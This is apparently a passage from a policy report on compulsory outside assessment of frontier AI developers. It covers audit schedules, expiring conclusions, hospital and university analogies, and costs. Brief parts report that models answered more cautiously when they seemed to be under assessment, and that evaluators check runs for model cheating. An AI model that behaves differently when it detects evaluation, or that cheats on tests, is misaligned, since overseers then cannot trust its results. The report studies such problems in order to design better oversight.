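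Amodei's other hope is a race to the top, in which companies compete to be responsible. He says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a particular good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention the practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The evidence is also Amodei's account of his own company. If he is right, a published assessment would make the race fairer, since recruits could compare companies' actual practices instead of their claims.

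The most straightforward benefit to developers is early warning of faults. Suppose an assessor finds a fault with a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost the developer $5 billion. Fixing it saves the developer $100 million on average, even if no regulator would have punished the company. This may be one reason developers fixed the problems that government institutes found in voluntary tests.

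### What developers asked for in 2026

The two developers with the most detailed public positions both support compulsory outside assessment, but they disagree about what should happen when a model does badly.

| | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory assessment | A yearly audit of compliance for large developers, and regular technical assessments for those above set capability thresholds | Regular review by at least one qualified evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment |
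| Stopping a release | Government evaluators recommend changes but cannot block a model | Government should be able to block or deter dangerous models; several methods offered |
| State laws | Federal law should replace state laws on the same risks | Federal law should replace them only if it is at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures |
| Protection from lawsuits | No blanket protection | Compliance should bring no immunity or legal presumption |

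OpenAI moved towards supporting compulsory assessment during the year. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) described independent audits as a core part of state safety laws, but warned states against "mission creep" and argued that federal experts should conduct highly technical reviews. On 9 September he called for compulsory national rules and endorsed four Californian bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of these bills, and said it changed its mind because its models had recently become much more capable.

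Less than a week later, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI could support the independent verification required by the FRONTIER Act, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), citing a Politico report. This was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessors to examine developers' work. It did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

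Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has asked for stronger government powers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards. But the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would allow this only if the danger were imminent and catastrophic and a judge approved. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. According to thezvi, Amodei treats that essay's legislative proposals as a minimum and opposes broadly replacing state laws with federal law.

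Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's September essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk was agreeing with a general argument, not taking a position on any particular policy. xAI had received an F in the AI Safety Index that summer.

The Next Web argues that a well-resourced developer already does everything OpenAI proposed in September, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. This criticism is only partly fair, because Lehane wants the rules to cover a handful of rich laboratories and exempt start-ups. A challenger growing quickly towards the threshold could still find the rules a burden, and it would have had less say in writing them.

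Developers also risk little by supporting an audit when a bad result cannot stop a release. A moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million, or 0.005% of the market leader's assumed $20 billion revenue. OpenAI supports a slightly stronger rule for government customers, which would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, but the rule does not specify a result that the model must achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the audits and the purchasing rule both rely on methods that do not yet exist, so a developer can endorse the requirement now and argue for an easy standard later. Its position on that standard, and on the penalty for failing it, will be much better evidence of what it is willing to accept.

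### Universities and AI developers

Universities have responded to high-stakes assessment for decades, but they differ from frontier developers in several ways that affect what their experience can teach.

| | Universities in the REF | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 157 took part in 2021 | About five leading American companies, and a few more elsewhere |
| Dependence on public money | QR funding is roughly 4% of English universities' income, and much more for some departments | A $10 million grant is 0.05% of the market leader's assumed revenue |
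| Speed of change | Grades from 2021 still determine funding in 2026 | In 2025 Ball described updates to models as almost weekly |
| Secrecy | Most of the assessed research is public | Much of the important evidence is confidential |
| Harm from one failure | Usually wasted money and weak research | Possibly death or injury to people who never used the model |

The finding most likely to carry over to AI developers is that organisations respond to the exact wording of the rules. Universities recruited professors before a census date and left out weaker staff when they were allowed to, and both practices became less attractive after the rules changed. This behaviour required administrators who read the rules carefully and had something to gain, and AI developers can afford to hire very good administrators. It did not require a large number of universities or much public money per university.

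Reputation would probably motivate developers too, as it did British universities, which hired professors who cost more each year than they earned in extra funding, partly for the prestige. A developer that ignores a small grant might still care about a grade published to its customers and recruits. Much of the cost of preparation would also fall on the assessed companies, as it does on universities. Developers would hold rehearsals, which are worth paying for if they uncover real faults but wasteful if staff only learn how to satisfy the assessor.

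The REF seems to have increased publications in economics and business mainly by prompting universities to employ more researchers, with no measurable gain in publications per author. A licence condition that similarly led an AI developer to employ more safety researchers could be worthwhile even if none of them became more productive. In the staffing example, 12 extra people were enough to make up for the work that the assessment had displaced.

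Estimates of how strongly universities respond to money do not apply to frontier AI developers. A sum that would persuade a dean to reorganise a department is too small to make a developer delay a frontier model by a week. Comparisons over time are also less useful because there are so few developers.

Dividing a fixed budget according to relative grades would also be risky, because a developer rewarded for beating its rivals would have a reason to keep a fix for a dangerous fault secret while other companies' models still had the fault. A history department may also gain funding at a rival's expense by keeping a good research method to itself, but the public loses little.

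An AI regulator also cannot tolerate as much gaming as a research funder can. If a university inflates its grade by choosing strategically which papers to submit, it takes some money that another university deserved, and the funder can correct the rules before the next exercise. If a developer games a security assessment and thieves then copy its model, the regulator can change the rules but cannot get the weights back.

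## How often to assess

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot, had started agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI blamed a training update and reversed it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied. An assessor who visited once a year would probably have missed the episode.

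### Four schedules

A regulator can set dates in advance, order an assessment when something happens, monitor a developer continuously, or send inspectors without warning.

| Schedule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates, such as once a year | Slow decline in security, staffing or management | Problems that come and go between visits |
| After an event, such as a new model, a large jump in capability or an incident | Big changes, soon after they happen | Gradual change, and events that the rule does not list or the developer does not report |
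| Continuous monitoring | Changes in a model's settings or behaviour, within hours or days | Abilities that nobody has yet used, and decisions made in meetings |
| Unannounced inspection | How staff work when they have had no time to prepare | Whatever happens between visits |

Fixed assessment dates are easy to plan for, and a developer cannot avoid them by arguing that nothing important has changed. But it can improve its practices temporarily for the assessment. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* tracked a hospital whose performance rose before its inspection, fell immediately afterwards and then levelled off with some of the improvement intact. Similarly, British academics rushed to publish papers before Research Excellence Framework deadlines.

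Continuous monitoring would have caught the change in GPT-4o, but it is weaker against dangers that have not appeared yet. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling ordinary conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Assessors can also monitor from inside the company, but the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", since assessors who share an office with the staff may find it hard to criticise them. Monitoring thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the developer is part of the fourth and highest assurance level, which is not yet feasible.

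Unannounced visits leave long gaps. If they came at random, twice a year on average, a developer would have a 61% chance of having no visit in any given three months.

### How much can change in a year

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it has doubled about every four months. At that rate it doubles three times between yearly audits, so the models at the second audit could handle tasks eight times as long as those at the first. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a faster estimate of 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold rise. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*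 (2025), put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, or a little over threefold a year. All these estimates come from METR's tests, so they do not confirm one another independently.

The newest measurements are the least certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was then using. Only 31 of those 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and a test cannot show how good a model is once it can do nearly all the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

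METR added much longer tasks in November, and Faisal estimates that the best models can handle tasks about a working week long. Even so, the full title of METR's report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The measured trend may also be steeper than the true one. In March, METR estimated that correcting errors in the assumed task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. If only the newest models needed the correction, an eightfold yearly rise would become 5.6-fold with a 30% cut, or 3.2-fold with a 60% cut.

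The trend also does not describe all kinds of work. Most of the tasks are in software, and success is easy to check. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to use a computer by looking at the screen. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that in OpenAI's own research, the length of task its models could finish grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. An eightfold rise in the time horizon also does not imply an eightfold rise in danger.

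Still, a threefold rise is enough to make last year's test of hacking ability a poor guide to this year's model. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a rule that requires a new assessment whenever capability jumps. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end, a gap larger than a year's growth at the four-month rate, so a developer could nearly always dispute whether a jump had happened. Regulators should rely mainly on triggers that are much easier to establish, such as a new training run, a new tool or a new group of users, and use capability tests to catch what those miss.

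Universities can be assessed much less often. REF 2029 comes eight years after REF 2021, and a history department will still have many of the same professors after that time, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete after one year. At the four-month rate, eight years would allow 24 doublings, or a 17-million-fold increase, though the trend in AI is unlikely to last that long.

### What hospitals do when inspectors arrive

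The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months, usually for a week. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used these visits to study whether patients fare better while inspectors are present. The study covered admissions from 2008 to 2012 at 1,984 hospitals under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. It compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Patients do not know when inspectors will come, so the two groups should be alike, and they were alike on the characteristics the researchers could check.

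| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Other weeks | Inspection weeks | Difference after adjusting for patients' characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.21% | 7.03% | −0.12 points (95% interval −0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | −0.38 points (95% interval −0.74 to −0.03) |

The hospitals admitted 244,787 of these patients during inspection weeks, so the adjusted difference amounts to about 290 fewer deaths, with an interval from roughly 25 to 540. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the drops from the reshuffled dates.

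The improvement faded soon after the inspectors left, Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny*. It also did not show up in the things inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers suspect that staff were simply more alert, though they did not observe what anyone did differently. Barnett told Fox News that more than 98% of the hospitals passed, so people seem to have behaved differently even though failure was rare.

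An AI assessor should therefore assume that the company behaves better than usual during a visit, and should ask for logs from the weeks before. The study cannot show whether the constant possibility of a visit makes hospitals safer all year, because they also faced that possibility in the comparison weeks.

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a Danish trial that randomly assigned 12 hospitals to surprise inspections and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors found no more faults at the hospitals they surprised, but this is weak evidence against surprise assessments of AI developers. Both groups met about 96% of the standards, which left few faults to find. The managers also knew that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation, so they had little reason to prepare for an announced visit, whereas a developer whose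 licence was at stake would have a strong reason to prepare.

Australia requires short-notice assessments for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, which gives 48 hours as an example of short notice. That much notice would also suit AI companies, since it is enough time to arrange secure access but not to rebuild a neglected monitoring system.

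Models may also respond differently when they detect that they are being assessed. According to Krywko, Transluce reported in August that frontier models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but they are a good reason to make some tests look like ordinary use.

### Conclusions that expire

An audit report can state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. An assessor might write that the version of a model tested on 12 January is safe to sell with web search but no other tools, and with the filters then in place. The conclusion would lapse after a year, or sooner if the model, its tools or its filters changed or if there was a serious incident.

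There is some evidence of how quickly audits go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested the fairness of language models by asking them to choose start-ups to invest in, changing only the founders' names and universities, and repeated the test about a year later. Of the four models in the first round, providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the service Facchini used. The fourth still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four-fifths of its original size. The bias persisted in the models' successors, so the conclusion of an out-of-date audit may still be correct. But providers gave at most six months' notice of changes, and sometimes none, while a yearly audit would need twelve months' notice.

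Brundage and colleagues want certificates to list their conditions and to be downgraded automatically when one is no longer met. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) finds the same principle in DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools. A tool's approval lapses after certain changes unless the applicant shows that it is still valid. AI governance documents usually have no expiry conditions, so people can cite them indefinitely.

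An expiry rule works only if someone can tell when a condition has failed. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of the identifying codes that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers. Over two months, none of the six model names they checked referred reliably to one fixed system. Outsiders therefore cannot use these codes to enforce an expiry rule. A licence could require the developer to keep a tamper-proof record of every version and its settings, which assessors could compare with the system customers are using.

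### A pass in January, retraining in March, new tools in May

Suppose a developer passes its assessment in January. In March it retrains the model, and in May it lets the model run programs and browse the company's internal files. If the next assessment is the following January, customers will have used the retrained model for ten months, and the new tools for eight, before any outsider examines them.

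A rule that covers only new models would catch the retraining but not the May change to the tools, which leaves the weights the same. A rule that covers both could waste a lot of effort if each change invalidated the whole January report. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, suggests recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on. Depending on the change, the assessor can then keep the evidence as it is, have a person review it, or test again.

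| January conclusion | After retraining in March | After the new tools in May |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help make biological weapons | Test again | Test again, since it can now run programs |
| The model could not break into a well-defended network, even without safeguards | Test again | Test again |
| Nobody can copy the weights unnoticed | No effect, if the new weights are under the same controls | Review, since the model can now read internal files |
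| The safety team can stop a release | No effect | No effect |

In May, the assessor has to test the retrained model with the tools attached. The March results cover only the model, and testing the tools with January's model would miss anything that depends on both changes. Continuous monitoring would record both changes even if the developer reported neither. An unannounced visit could check that the record was complete and that engineers had not been using the retrained model internally for weeks before its test.

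A yearly review suits the last row of the table, along with the board's oversight, the training of security staff, plans for handling incidents, and protection for employees who raise concerns. These usually change slowly, and assessors need time and interviews to judge them. The yearly Illinois audit is much better suited to this work than to testing models. A few events should still bring the review forward, such as the departure of half the safety team or a decision to weaken the safety framework.

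### What should happen to the licence or the money

When a conclusion lapses, nobody knows whether the model would still pass, which is different from knowing that it would fail. Suspending the whole licence would punish customers for missing evidence. The regulator could instead let the developer keep selling the January version while assessors test the March one, and keep the May tools switched off until their test is finished. If an incident shows that the January version is dangerous, the regulator should restrict that version too.

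As an exception, a developer should be able to install urgent repairs immediately and have them tested afterwards. Fixing a flaw in its filters changes the system, but making the fix wait for an assessor would leave users exposed for longer.

The rule should also depend on who caused the delay. If the developer has not supplied the model or the records, it should not release the new version until the assessment is done. If the assessors are short of staff, the regulator could allow limited use, for example by a few vetted customers, instead of approving the model automatically.

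A government that pays developers for good assessment results could suspend payments when a conclusion expires, then resume them and pay the withheld amount if the developer passes again. A small laboratory that relies on a grant for half its budget might not survive the wait, so it should get a grace period. If the benefit is legal protection, a court should ask whether the audit covered the version that caused the harm. None of these measures works for published weights, because the developer cannot recall them.

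### The price of frequent assessment

METR's time-horizon evaluations take at least one to two weeks each. The runs should need only about a day, but equipment breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. The market leader in the earlier example loses $2.7 million for each day a major model is late, so a two-week delay costs it about $38 million. Most updates are worth much less than a major model, but there are far more of them.

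Suppose five developers each make 50 updates a year. Testing every update for two weeks would take 500 team-weeks, enough to keep ten expert teams busy all year. If instead 40 of each developer's updates were minor and only recorded, eight got a one-day test, and two got the full two weeks, the total would fall to 28 team-weeks. A single team could manage that if the developers did not all release at once. An audit practitioner quoted in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also warned against reassessing a system after every minor change.

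The saving depends on who decides which updates are minor. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate, and a developer in a hurry will want to count more updates as minor. The assessor could pick ten of a developer's 40 minor updates at random and give each a one-day test. If the developer had mislabelled four of the 40, the assessor would have a 70% chance of picking at least one of them. Doing this for all five developers would add about ten team-weeks a year.
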